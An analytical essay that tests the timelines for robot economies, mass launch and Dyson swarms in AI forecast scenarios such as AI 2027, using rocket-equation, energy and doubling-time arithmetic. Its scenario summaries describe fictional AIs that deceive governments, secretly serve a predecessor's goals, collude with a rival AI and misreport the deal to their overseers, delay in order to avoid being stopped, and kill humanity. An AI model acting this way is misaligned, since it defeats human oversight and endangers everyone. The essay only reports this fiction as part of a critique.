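# From robot factories to space industry: the timelines in AI scenario endings and how they hold up

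## AI scenario endings, robot economies and the measures used to check them

A narrative AI forecast predicts how artificial intelligence will develop by telling a story with dates. Its last part, the scenario ending, covers what happens once superhuman AI exists, meaning AI that is better than the best people at practically every mental task. In several endings, robots then build factories, rockets launch in large numbers, machines mine other worlds, and eventually satellites all around the Sun collect its light. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues.

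### What kind of claim an ending makes

Governments and companies usually write scenarios in sets. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways events could unfold up to 2030, so that policymakers can test their assumptions against each. CFG, a Brussels think tank, based its AI scenarios partly on the oil company Shell's energy scenarios and the UN climate panel's pathways. The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for this approach on the grounds that a strategy should account for several possible futures and not depend on a single prediction.

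A narrative forecast follows only one path, perhaps with a fork near the end, and has to date each event even where the author would rather give a range of years. This lets readers compare the forecast with what happened. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* describes a plan to write one or two specific scenarios, wait a few months, see what came true, and change the method accordingly.

Some AI scenarios are recommendations. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes *AI 2027* as a descriptive forecast and announces a forthcoming prescriptive scenario about what the US government should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the team's later scenario a wish list. A date in a wish list shows when its writers think something could happen if people chose well, so it doesn't belong in the same column as a predicted date.

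In the ending of an AI scenario, forecasters say in what order factories, mines and rockets will follow superhuman AI, and how soon. This is the less studied part of the argument. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, examines the common claim that Dyson swarms and similar technologies will arrive a few years after AI research is automated. It divides the claim into two parts: that AI systems will improve very fast once they do all of the AI research, and that enough such systems can then build the technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI found that people had thought hard about how good the AIs might be but rarely about how difficult any particular technology is. It proposes defining one technology concretely, fixing some assumptions about the AI, and estimating the time or resources needed.

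### The common sequence

Put together, the endings describe a sequence of five steps. Each has a quantity that an outsider can count or calculate.

1. Converted car factories. AI companies buy existing plants, or contract with their owners, and refit them to make robots. Car plants are a natural choice because they already have assembly lines, trained workers and suppliers of motors, batteries and electronics. The quantity to watch is robots per month.

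2. A self-expanding robot economy. Robots build and run factories, mines and power plants under AI direction, with little human labor, and most of the output goes into more robots and more factories. Scenario authors often place this in special economic zones (SEZs), areas where AI plans production and ordinary permits do not apply. Here the quantity is the time the robot economy takes to become twice as large.

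3. Mass launch. The factories turn out rockets, and the rockets carry equipment into space. Two figures describe this: mass to orbit (the total payload put into orbit in a given period, in metric tons) and launch cadence (the number of launches in that period).

4. Industry on other bodies. Machines on the Moon, on asteroids or on Mercury dig up local material and make things from it, including more machines. What matters most is how much of its own equipment such an outpost can make without deliveries from Earth.

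5. Collectors around the Sun. Satellites in solar orbit turn sunlight into power, and their number grows until they catch a noticeable share of the Sun's output.

The stages come in this order because converted plants supply the first robots, the robot economy supplies the rockets, and the rockets deliver the first machines to places where launching material into space is much cheaper.

Few endings contain all five steps. One branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, for instance, goes from an industrial race between China and the United States to terraforming Mars (making it habitable for people) and then to other galaxies. Authors may leave out a step because the story doesn't need it, or because they expect superhuman AI to find another way. In either case, the material in a satellite has to leave a planet, moon or asteroid, and the physics of leaving is the same in every story.

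### Low Earth orbit and the rocket equation

Low Earth orbit extends from a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite stays there because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. At a height of 400 kilometers, it must travel at about 7.7 kilometers per second, and it circles the planet in about an hour and a half. Most of the energy needed to reach that orbit goes into speed, since lifting a kilogram 400 kilometers accounts for less than 4 of the roughly 33 megajoules it must gain (own arithmetic; calculations marked this way use standard physical values and are not taken from a cited work).

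A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backwards. The difficulty is that it has to carry the propellant it will burn later, and the propellant it burns now must accelerate that load as well. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out the consequence in a paper of 1903. In modern notation:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed the rocket can achieve, vₑ is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine, m₀ is the mass at lift-off and m₁ is the mass when the propellant has run out. Turned around, the equation gives the mass ratio:

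m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Launching from Earth is difficult because the lift-off mass grows exponentially with the speed the rocket must reach, so each extra kilometer per second multiplies that mass.

A rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 kilometers per second to reach low orbit, which is the orbital speed plus the losses to gravity and air resistance during the climb. If it burns methane and oxygen with an exhaust speed of 3.4 kilometers per second, the ratio of its mass at liftoff to its mass after the burn is e^(9.4/3.4), or about 15.9. A rocket of 1,000 tons on the pad therefore burns about 937 tons and has 63 tons left (own arithmetic), including tanks, engines and electronics. If the structure weighs 50 tons, the payload is 13 tons, and a structure 10 tons heavier than planned reduces it to 3 tons.

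This is why orbital rockets have stages. The lower part drops off when its tanks are empty, so the engines above don't have to accelerate dead weight. Landing a rocket for reuse also reduces its payload, because legs, heat shields and reserved propellant take up part of the small remainder. The same equation applies to Starship, the large rocket whose two stages SpaceX aims to recover.

Better propellant helps, within limits. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of around 4.4 kilometers per second, which lowers the ratio to about 8.5 (own arithmetic), but hydrogen needs much bulkier tanks. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's work as a successful use of this sort of calculation. Forty-one years before the first rocket crossed the edge of space, he found that liquid fuels, unlike gunpowder, could reach the speeds needed for space travel.

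### Why material is cheaper to send from the Moon or Mercury

To leave a planet or moon for good, an object needs enough energy to climb out of its gravity. Per kilogram this is GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the body and R its radius. The same quantity equals half the square of the escape speed, the speed at which something thrown from the surface never falls back. A small, light body has a shallow gravity well, and the differences are large (own arithmetic throughout the table):

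| Body | Escape speed | Least energy per kilogram | Lift-off mass per ton sent away by rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 62.6 MJ (17.4 kWh) | about 41 tons |
| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9.0 MJ (2.5 kWh) | about 3.5 tons |
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 MJ (0.8 kWh) | about 2 tons |

A kilogram needs about seven times as much energy to leave the Earth as to leave Mercury, and about 22 times as much as to leave the Moon. The last column assumes the methane rocket from the example above and counts its empty tanks and engines as part of the ton. Only the Earth figure in that column includes losses to gravity and air resistance on the way up.

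The Moon and Mercury have another advantage, which is that they have almost no atmosphere. On Earth, an object moving at escape speed near the ground would burn up. On an airless body, an electromagnetic track called a mass driver can accelerate material along the surface to escape speed and release it. This uses no propellant, so the exponential in the rocket equation doesn't apply, and the launch takes only the energy in the middle column plus whatever the machine loses as heat.

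The table covers only the energy needed to escape a body's gravity. Moving material to a different distance from the Sun takes more energy, which can be considerable for Mercury because it orbits deep in the Sun's gravity. Collectors that stay near Mercury's orbit mostly avoid this.

### Doubling time

Scenario endings rest on growth that feeds on itself. The natural measure of such growth is doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades at present.

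The test for any such claim takes two lines:

number of doublings = log₂(final amount / starting amount)

time needed = number of doublings × doubling time

Suppose a baker has 2 grams of live yeast that doubles every 90 minutes and wants 500 grams. That is a 250-fold increase, which takes just under eight doublings (log₂(250) ≈ 7.97), or about 12 hours. The calculation also works in reverse. If the baker promises the 500 grams in 6 hours, the yeast must double about every 45 minutes, and anyone who knows yeast can judge whether it does.

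The test is useful even when the starting amount and the goal are known only roughly, because being wrong by a factor of two about either shifts the answer by just one doubling. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because the answer is proportional to it. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, a thousandfold increase about 10 and a millionfold increase about 20.

The test assumes a constant doubling time, so it underestimates the total time if growth slows and overestimates it if growth speeds up. Yeast slows when it runs out of sugar, and a factory may slow because it runs out of copper or customers.

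Yearly amounts and running totals also need separate treatment. If a mine's yearly output doubles every year, the total mined since it opened is close to twice the latest year's output. Mixing up the two therefore causes an error of about one doubling under rapid growth, and a much larger error under slow growth.

### Price and cost

The price of a launch is what a customer pays, and the cost is what the operator spends. Reports about cheap spaceflight often use one in place of the other.

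The average cost of a flight, the cost of one more flight and the price charged can differ widely. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on its factory and staff however often it flies, plus $10 million on each flight. The average cost is $60 million with 20 flights a year and $20 million with 100, but one more flight costs $10 million in both cases. If no competitor can undercut the company, it may charge $70 million throughout, even as its average cost falls by two thirds. A company can also sell below cost for a while to win business.

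Prices per kilogram are also easy to misread, because they usually divide the launch price by the largest payload the rocket could carry. A customer who fills half the rocket pays twice as much per kilogram. For an operator that launches its own satellites, or a robot economy that builds rockets for its own use, only the cost matters, because no market price applies.

### Swarm and sphere

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that catch most of the starlight, and that astronomers could look for their waste heat. The solid shell that many people picture would not stay centered on the star. The star would exert no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so after a small push the shell would drift until it hit the star. The parts of a rigid shell also can't all orbit at once, so the material would have to bear the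 star's gravity, which would require far more strength than any known substance has.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors, each on its own orbit around the Sun, so none has to support another. The looser term "Dyson sphere" is often used for swarms too, and Epoch AI uses both names for the same goal.

Unlike a solid shell, a Dyson swarm delivers power from the first collector and has no natural point of completion, so a date for one can only be checked if it comes with the share of sunlight captured or the total mass of the collectors. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A swarm that caught one millionth of this would supply roughly 20 million times the power humanity uses today (own arithmetic), but the Sun would still look practically unchanged from outside.

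## The race ending of AI 2027: satellites around the Sun by 2035

The story in *AI 2027* splits into two endings in autumn 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company leading the field, has evidence that its best AI system is working against it, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. In the race ending, the committee decides not to, because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The authors finished this ending first, then wrote the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome.

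AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, once AI begins to speed up AI research, and that the progress it assigns to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. In November 2025 the forecasters added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI (AI that can do the mental work people do), and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. The calendar years can therefore shift without weakening the argument much. An outsider can still check the gaps between them, about two years from the first robot factories to the takeover and about five more to the satellites.

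### From the first zones to the rings of satellites

By mid-2028 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, is far better than the best people in every field. It persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs persuade Beijing of the same about the US. Both governments set up networks of special economic zones to speed up rearmament, and Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Human workers, many of whom have lost their jobs to AI, do much of the early construction for very good pay. Agent-5 directs their work in detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity is used to expand production further.

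By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. At that rate, a year's output would be about twenty times the roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). AI 2027 puts the doubling time of this economy at about a year if it had to supply itself with everything, and at less than a year while it can trade with people. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that trade helps enormously at first, when the robot economy is small and can run on deliveries and scrap from human industry. Trade helps less as the robot economy's needs outgrow what people can supply.

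In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the existing zones, and governments open new ones around the world. Large numbers of drones from the zones speed up the manufacturing needed for space exploration.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old and new special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it builds around the remaining human areas, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots spread through the solar system. By 2035 "trillions of tons of planetary material" orbit the Sun as rings of satellites. The main text gives no rocket count, launch rate or source for the material.

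In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the AI goes to space for resources. If the Earth is special to Agent-4, the earlier system whose goals its successors serve, the AI can preserve it and harvest Mercury and the asteroids instead. According to another note, Agent-5 is in no hurry because it would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe by starting to colonize space a few years later, while a rash move might let people stop it for good. Consensus-1 also waits unusually long before it turns on humanity.

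The plot doesn't depend on the satellites being finished by 2035. An AI with these motives would lose almost nothing by finishing them in 2045 or 2065, so the date has to rest on AI 2027's estimate of how fast industry can grow.

### Where the one-year doubling comes from

AI 2027 starts from the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. It predicts that superintelligent AI will convert them to make robots, and that the robots will keep building factories until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own mines and power. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the conversion in the scenario is about five times as fast as the wartime one. They consider this a reasonable guess with a million superintelligences in charge, though they are very uncertain.

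American factories built roughly 19,000 aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944, so wartime output doubled about every 15 months (own arithmetic from standard historical counts). At five times that speed, output would double every three months and quadruple in six. The zones would therefore already need to make about 250,000 robots a month in mid-2028 to reach a million a month by December. That is about five times the current rate for industrial robots. Aircraft output grew faster in the earliest phase of rearmament, from a lower base, so the analogy could probably allow for a lower starting rate.

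Conversion is also limited by the number of existing factories. Once the car plants make aircraft, there are no more car plants to convert. American aircraft output rose by only about an eighth between 1943 and 1944, though orders were leveling off too. Conversion can therefore explain a fast start, but not growth beyond the size of the existing economy.

AI 2027 uses the example of a car factory, which it says produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the estimate in a note. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, but a low building should need less structure per square foot than a skyscraper, so the plant probably weighs well under a million tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Scaling the skyscraper's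 weight by floor area gives about 590,000 tons for the plant, and it would produce that weight in cars in under five months (own arithmetic).

A factory that has made its own weight in cars has not made another factory, however. The Shanghai plant buys steel, glass, chips and battery materials from suppliers with their own mines, mills and power stations, and a robot economy would have to duplicate those as well. AI 2027 offers the weight comparison fairly loosely, as a reason to think a robotic economy could "perhaps" copy itself within a year.

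The AI Frontiers estimate of roughly one doubling a year includes the suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, based it on 2017 figures for 402 American industries. He assumed that robots and computer chips do all the work, production methods stay the same and nearly all output goes back into new capacity. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months, and growth slows further if it also replaces fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. With full reinvestment but no fossil fuels, Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one. *The Industrial Explosion* also gives a doubling time of about one year for robot factories that use current physical technology.

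Binder's analysis, published more than a year after the scenario, supports the figure in *AI 2027* much better than the car factory does, but it counts against the scenario's dates. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's projection, robot output climbs from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. In *AI 2027*, it passes a rate of 12 million a year within about six months of the first special economic zones.

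Electricity is a particular problem. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two the second, because power already makes up a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which models the transition sector by sector, likewise projects that utilities grow slowest, while machinery and metals double within months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Its argument is that a sector must first produce enough to replace its own capital and everything other industries contributed to it, and that the economy cannot grow faster than its slowest essential sector can do this. In the story, robots cover the prairies with solar panels only in 2030, after the growth that needs the power.

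Some estimates of the doubling time are shorter than a year. In Part 2, running all machinery around the clock cuts it from about 16 months to 12 (calculated here from the paper's growth rates). *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also lets the economy change its methods, for instance by building cheaper plant that wears out sooner and by choosing the cheapest recipe for each product from any American table since 1947. This lowers the central estimate to between four and eight months.

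*AI 2027* says that a doubling time of one year could dramatically underestimate the pace of growth. Plants and insects often double in weeks, and it suggests that very sophisticated robots might eventually do the same. Its most extreme example describes something like an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months, with other artificial organisms turning it into useful products. The arithmetic works, since a single cell ten micrometers across would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover the sea (own arithmetic). But this is weak evidence about rockets, because organisms that copy themselves this fast assemble themselves from dissolved nutrients, and none of them makes refined aluminum or a rocket engine.

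AI 2027 doesn't rely on the algae. It has economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. If the economy initially doubles every twenty years, its doubling time falls to about 7.6 months (own arithmetic), near the slow end of the range in Part 3.

Neither side worries much about raw materials. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the robots to use human mines at first and later to strip-mine the seabed and refine ores by new chemical methods. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Both are discussing an economy on Earth, where the material is close to the factories.

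### Twenty-nine doublings or three

"Trillions" means at least two trillion tons. The test below uses one trillion, which makes the scenario easier to achieve, and considers rockets first. The Miami Herald reports that SpaceX put 2,213 metric tons into orbit in 2025, over 80 percent of the world total.

1,000,000,000,000 / 2,213 ≈ 452 million

log₂(452 million) ≈ 28.8

Launched mass therefore has to double about 29 times. To do so in the five years from 2030 to 2035, it would have to double about every two months. At one doubling a year, this would take about 29 years, so a start in 2030 would end around 2059. At one doubling every 7.6 months, the rate implied by AI 2027's own growth figure, it would take about 18 years (our arithmetic here and in the rest of this section).

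Small corrections barely change this. The starting figure is a yearly amount and the goal is a running total, and correcting for that shortens the 29 years to about 28 and the two months to 1.9. Counting every country's launches reduces the number of doublings needed by a third of a doubling. If mass to orbit grew 32-fold between 2025 and 2030, five fewer doublings would be needed after that, but the remaining 24 would still have to come every two and a half months, and the fastest estimate in Part 3 is four months per doubling.

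A defender of the ending can reply that today's rocket launches are a poor starting point for the estimate, because people launch little mass largely for lack of customers with a reason to pay for more. In the story, Earth has an enormous robot economy by 2030, and the AI could redirect it to making launch equipment, much as governments switched car plants to making bombers. Output of one product can rise a thousandfold this way while the economy as a whole hardly grows.

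This is a reasonable objection, and it changes the answer completely. Humanity now takes roughly 100 billion tons of material a year from the ground, forests and fields. Reaching a trillion tons a year would take a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. With one doubling a year, the robot economy would be handling a trillion tons annually by about 2033, and the running total would pass a trillion slightly earlier, which would make the 2035 date easy to meet.

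The table adds two starting points in between, using round figures for world production.

| Starting point | Tons per year | Doublings to a trillion tons | Time at one doubling a year | Doubling time needed to finish in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's mass to orbit, 2025 | 2,213 | 28.8 | 29 years | 2.1 months |
| World production of cars and trucks | about 150 million | 12.7 | 13 years | 4.7 months |
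| World steel production | about 1.9 billion | 9.0 | 9 years | 6.6 months |
| World material use | about 100 billion | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 18 months |

The first and last rows are 25 doublings apart, so with the same one-year doubling time, the choice of starting point moves the date by about 25 years. AI 2027 has an appendix on the growth rate, but a reader who accepts all of it could still arrive at either 2033 or 2059.

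Launched mass is too low a starting point, since an AI in control of the world's factories could surely build more rockets than there is demand for today. Total material use is too high, because nearly half of it is sand, gravel and other building minerals, and much of the rest is crops and fuel. Digging up a ton of gravel is much easier than putting a ton of satellites into orbit around the Sun. Making cars and steel is probably closer to the work involved, though satellites are harder to make than either.

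To handle a trillion tons a year by 2035, the robot economy would need to start 2030 at about 31 billion tons a year if it doubled yearly. That is nearly a third of what humanity uses today. If it doubled every 7.6 months, it would need to start at about 4 billion tons a year, roughly twice the world's steel production.

The robots in the story would handle close to the amount of material that the faster doubling time requires, but only about a ninth of what the slower one requires. AI 2027 gives its last firm number for the end of 2028, when a million robots are built each month. At the authors' growth rates, production would reach between 2 and 4 million a month fourteen months later, with perhaps 20 to 30 million robots built in the meantime. Working around the clock, 30 million robots would work as many hours as about 125 million people. At today's world average of material per worker,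 they would handle some 3.6 billion tons a year.

The estimate is crude, and a robot designed by a superintelligence might do the work of many people. Still, the estimate fits poorly with AI 2027's description of early 2030, when the robot economy fills large parts of the ocean. Spread over a tenth of the ocean's surface, 30 million robots would come to less than one per square kilometer. Either most of what floats there is solar panels and other simple equipment, or the robot economy has grown faster than the rates AI 2027 gives.

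### Seven billion launches

So far the test has treated a ton on the ground and a ton in space as the same thing. Suppose instead that rockets carry the whole trillion tons up from Earth. The Space Review gives the payload of Starship's third version as up to 100 tons to low Earth orbit. At a more generous 150 tons a flight:

1,000,000,000,000 / 150 ≈ 6.7 billion flights

Spread over five years, this is 42 launches every second. A rocket of Starship's size burns about 5,000 tons of propellant, a little over a fifth of it methane, so each flight uses about 1,000 tons of methane. All the flights together would burn about 6.7 trillion tons of methane. The world's proven reserves of natural gas are around 200 trillion cubic meters, or about 140 billion tons, so the launches would need nearly 50 times as much gas.

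Even that is optimistic about the rockets. At 100 tons a flight, the number of launches rises to 10 billion and the methane needed to more than 70 times the reserves. The satellites would also have to go beyond low Earth orbit to orbit the Sun. Escaping Earth's gravity from low orbit takes about another 3.2 kilometers per second, and by the rocket equation only about 40 percent of the mass there would get away, with the rest burned as propellant.

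Gas reserves are not quite a hard limit, because chemical plants can make methane from carbon dioxide, water and electricity. The plants would need at least as much energy as the methane contains, which averages about 2,100 terawatts over five years, more than a hundred times the power humanity uses today. Burning the methane would heat the Earth's surface by about 4 watts per square meter on average, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The AI, having killed nearly everyone, may not care about the climate, but it would have to build the power stations first, and electricity is the slowest-growing sector in Binder's estimates.

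Hydrogen rockets would have the same energy problem. A launcher that used no propellant and wasted no energy would avoid most of it, but lifting a trillion tons out of the Earth's gravity would still take at least 62.6 megajoules per kilogram. Spread over five years, that is about 400 terawatts, or some 20 times present world power use.

Launching the same trillion tons from the Moon would take about 18 terawatts, close to what humanity uses now, and launching it from Mercury would take about three times as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention using material from Mercury and the asteroids as a way to spare the Earth, if the AI happens to value it. On these figures, the AI would have to go there anyway to finish by 2035.

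This weakens the reply about redirecting an existing economy. However large the robot economy on Earth becomes, only rockets can carry the equipment for new mines and factories to the Moon or Mercury. The last stage of growth therefore starts from whatever equipment has landed there. Landing a million tons on the Moon would take roughly 60,000 flights of a 100-ton rocket, because most of what reaches low orbit would be propellant for the rest of the trip. That is far more flights than operators make today, but far fewer than seven billion.

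Growing from a million tons to a trillion takes another 20 doublings, or one every three months for five years, if each ton of equipment sends up only a ton of material a year. Mining machinery can move many times its own weight, though. If each ton could dig, process and launch a thousand tons a year, ten doublings would be enough, and the outpost would have six months for each. *AI 2027* gives neither the mass of equipment that lands nor the amount each ton could send up, and the 2035 date depends mostly on those two numbers.

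## The slowdown ending of AI 2027 and the endings of other scenarios

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* reaches space at about the same time as the race ending, but humans survive and can go there. In autumn 2027 the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain drops the system it distrusts and starts again with a weaker one whose reasoning researchers can read. The delay lasts only a few months. By February 2028 the third AI in the new series, Safer-3, beats top human experts at nearly every mental task, and in April Safer-4 is far smarter than any person in every field.

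### From car plants to a bargain over space

In February 2028 the United States and China both announce special economic zones. American car plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. AI 2027 projects that production will reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

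The step from 100,000 to a million is harder to follow. If plants made one robot in place of each car, it would take every car plant in the country. The target looks more feasible by weight, because a tenth of the plants produce about 200,000 tons of cars a month, enough material for a million machines of 200 kilograms each (own arithmetic here and in the rest of this section). The million also includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment. According to a note, many of the "robots" can't move around and are really new machine tools.

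As in the race ending, the speed depends on AIs that direct every worker in detail, and here they also track every supplier. As a precedent, *AI 2027* cites a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. It takes this with "a massive grain of salt" and adds that it would otherwise have projected much faster growth. The precedent is fairly weak anyway, because Musk could buy finished chips, while the zones have to make new kinds of machines whose suppliers don't exist yet.

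In AI 2027, the slowdown delays AI research but has little effect on industry. The slowdown ending is even due to reach a million robots a month about half a year before the race ending does. OpenBrain starts buying car plants in February 2028, whereas the special economic zones in the race ending appear only in the middle of that year.

Space first comes up in July 2028, when two AIs negotiate over its resources. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, secretly tells the American AI Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and wants to spend the future gathering power and computing hardware, "gradually colonizing the stars for resources". Safer-4 replies that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with colonies. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the Americans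 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of the resources.

Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while the Chinese leadership hears about a peace treaty. A year later, the two AIs have already agreed on how to share the resources in space and designed a third AI to enforce the agreement, but ownership of those resources is still listed as a decision for people to make together.

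In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, fusion power becomes commonplace in 2029, along with robots and quantum computers. Fusion could speed up the growth in electricity, which Binder expects to be slow, but only if the plants are quick and cheap to build. *AI 2027* gives no figures for their cost or output.

### What settling the Solar System would involve

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, "The rockets start launching" around 2030, after a bloodless coup in China and the creation of a world government. In the next sentence, people are terraforming and settling the Solar System and preparing to go beyond it. AI 2027 gives no dates for this expansion and no numbers of rockets, tons or settlers. It predicts only, in a note, that life will have changed much more dramatically by 2035 or so.

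Rockets already launch every few days, so the line must mean that many more will launch. It gives no figure, so nobody could check in 2031 whether the forecast had come true.

Terraforming is also a far larger job than the story's pace suggests, if it means giving Mars the same air pressure as Earth. Because Mars has weak gravity, each square meter of ground would need about 27 tons of gas above it to produce that pressure. The whole planet would need roughly 3.9 quadrillion tons, nearly 4,000 times the trillion tons used above to test the race ending. Mars's present atmosphere has less than 1 percent of that mass.

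Even if an industry on Mars were already handling 100 billion tons a year in 2030, as much as humanity handles now, it would need about 15 doublings to reach 3.9 quadrillion tons a year. At one doubling a year, the atmosphere would be finished in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Settlers could manage with a thinner atmosphere, and machines might release some of the gas by heating ice and rock. Domed towns would need almost none of that gas. No one can estimate a date without knowing which of these the story describes.

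### Superintelligence in the 2030s, then galaxies

Romeo Dean, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* on three Sundays in 2025 and calls its endings weak. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading AI companies at the start of 2033, and the plot then splits according to how fast AI advances.

In the fast branch, an American company discovers learning algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data, and it has a superintelligence by the end of that summer. The AI is fond of people the way a child is fond of toys. Within months it has transformed the Earth and grown restless, and it launches self-copying probes. They turn planets, then stars and eventually galaxies into a material for running simulations that the AI enjoys. The launch has no date, but in Dean's summary the probes convert our Solar System after about a hundred years.

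Those two scales are inconsistent. Nothing travels faster than light, so the probes could get at most 100 light-years away in a century, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. Either the probes reach the galaxies long after the end of the Earth, or a century is far too short.

Kokotajlo raised a different objection, asking why an AI would get bored as a growing child does and why a probe would come back to destroy the Earth. He suggested instead that an AI that learns from little data might also have unstable goals, so that its values change as its copies build their own culture. Dean printed the objection in a footnote and called Kokotajlo's explanation much better than his own.

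In the slow branch, the AIs learn on the job, and progress depends on how many are at work. China has more robots and cheaper chips, and gets superintelligence in June 2035. Its leaders then give the AI control of nearly a billion robots. With new materials and mining methods, the robot economy starts to double every month.

Before that, China's robots increase from 200 million in early 2032 to nearly a billion in late 2035, doubling about every 19 months. Superintelligence therefore speeds up growth almost twentyfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimated a doubling time of four months at the shortest, for an economy using known production methods. Dean's figure requires industrial technology that nobody has invented, which he supposes a superintelligence would provide.

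The choice of starting point moved the date of the race ending by about 25 years, but if the monthly doubling lasted, it would move the date by only about two years. But the doubling can't last long on Earth. After twelve months, a billion robots would become about 4 trillion. At 70 kilograms each, they would weigh about 290 billion tons, roughly three times all the material humanity takes from the Earth in a year, not counting the factories that made them.

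*A 2032 Takeoff Story* doesn't follow the growth that far but skips to the AI's long-term plan, in which people settle as many galaxies as possible, the Earth becomes a museum and robots or settlers terraform Mars. China governs 90 percent of the galaxies according to the story and 95 percent according to the summary, and other nations get the rest. The story gives no year for any of these steps. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a forecast of who will own it doesn't help predict what happens this century.

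### Mars before the Moon

A year-by-year scenario from early 2025 that runs to 2040 has more dates and quantities for space than any of the others. Its AIs surpass people in coding, mathematics and AI research in 2028, but people still run companies and governments in the early 2030s, and AIs do all executive work only by 2040.

Robots enter the economy later than in *AI 2027*, and their growth starts from a larger base. Factories ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033. By 2035 the world's robots do the work of about a billion people, and by 2040 they do the work of 4.5 trillion. That is about twelve doublings in five years, or one every five months, within the range of four to eight months in Part 3. Growth dips in 2036 because resources run short, a detail most endings leave out.

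By 2035 nuclear rockets can fly to Mars at any time, though at a much higher cost per ton. Ordinary rockets have to wait for the planets to line up, about every 26 months. By the end of 2037 American and Chinese factories on Mars are building more factories, fast enough to cover the planet by 2055, and they have begun sending probes to claim other planets. The two countries also fire missiles at each other's Martian factories. Before the missiles hit, AI diplomats agree to split the Solar System, and the missiles fly on into interstellar space.

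In this scenario, rivalry drives all this building. Neither country can risk letting the other get ahead, and within each country the rich compete for status. Eventually the growth continues by itself, as mining robots produce metal for more mining robots, and the people who own everything on paper no longer follow what is happening.

By 2038 the missiles are farther away than the Voyager probes, which left Earth in 1977. To get there in two years, they would have to travel at about 500 kilometers per second. No chemical rocket could come near that speed, and the missiles have fusion engines. The scenario's fast traffic between planets depends on engines that nobody has built.

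A reader objected that the Moon should come first because it is closer and has useful minerals and plenty of power. The author answered "Maybe!" and said he had a vague impression, from asking an AI, that the Moon was surprisingly poor in important elements. The reader asked which ones and got no answer in the thread, but the scenario mentions carbon, nitrogen and various metals. It also has major bases at the Moon's poles. The reader and the author therefore disagree more about where robots would multiply than about where they would land first.

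Both have a point, depending on what the industry is for. Mars is better for factories that have to make nearly all their own parts, because its air supplies carbon and nitrogen, while the Moon is better for factories that still need parts from Earth, which is three days away. If Martian factories doubled every five months and had to rely on ordinary rockets, they would grow about 36-fold between deliveries, and a single missing component could stop them for two years. The Moon is also better for launching satellites, because sending a kilogram away from Mars takes about four and a half times as much energy.

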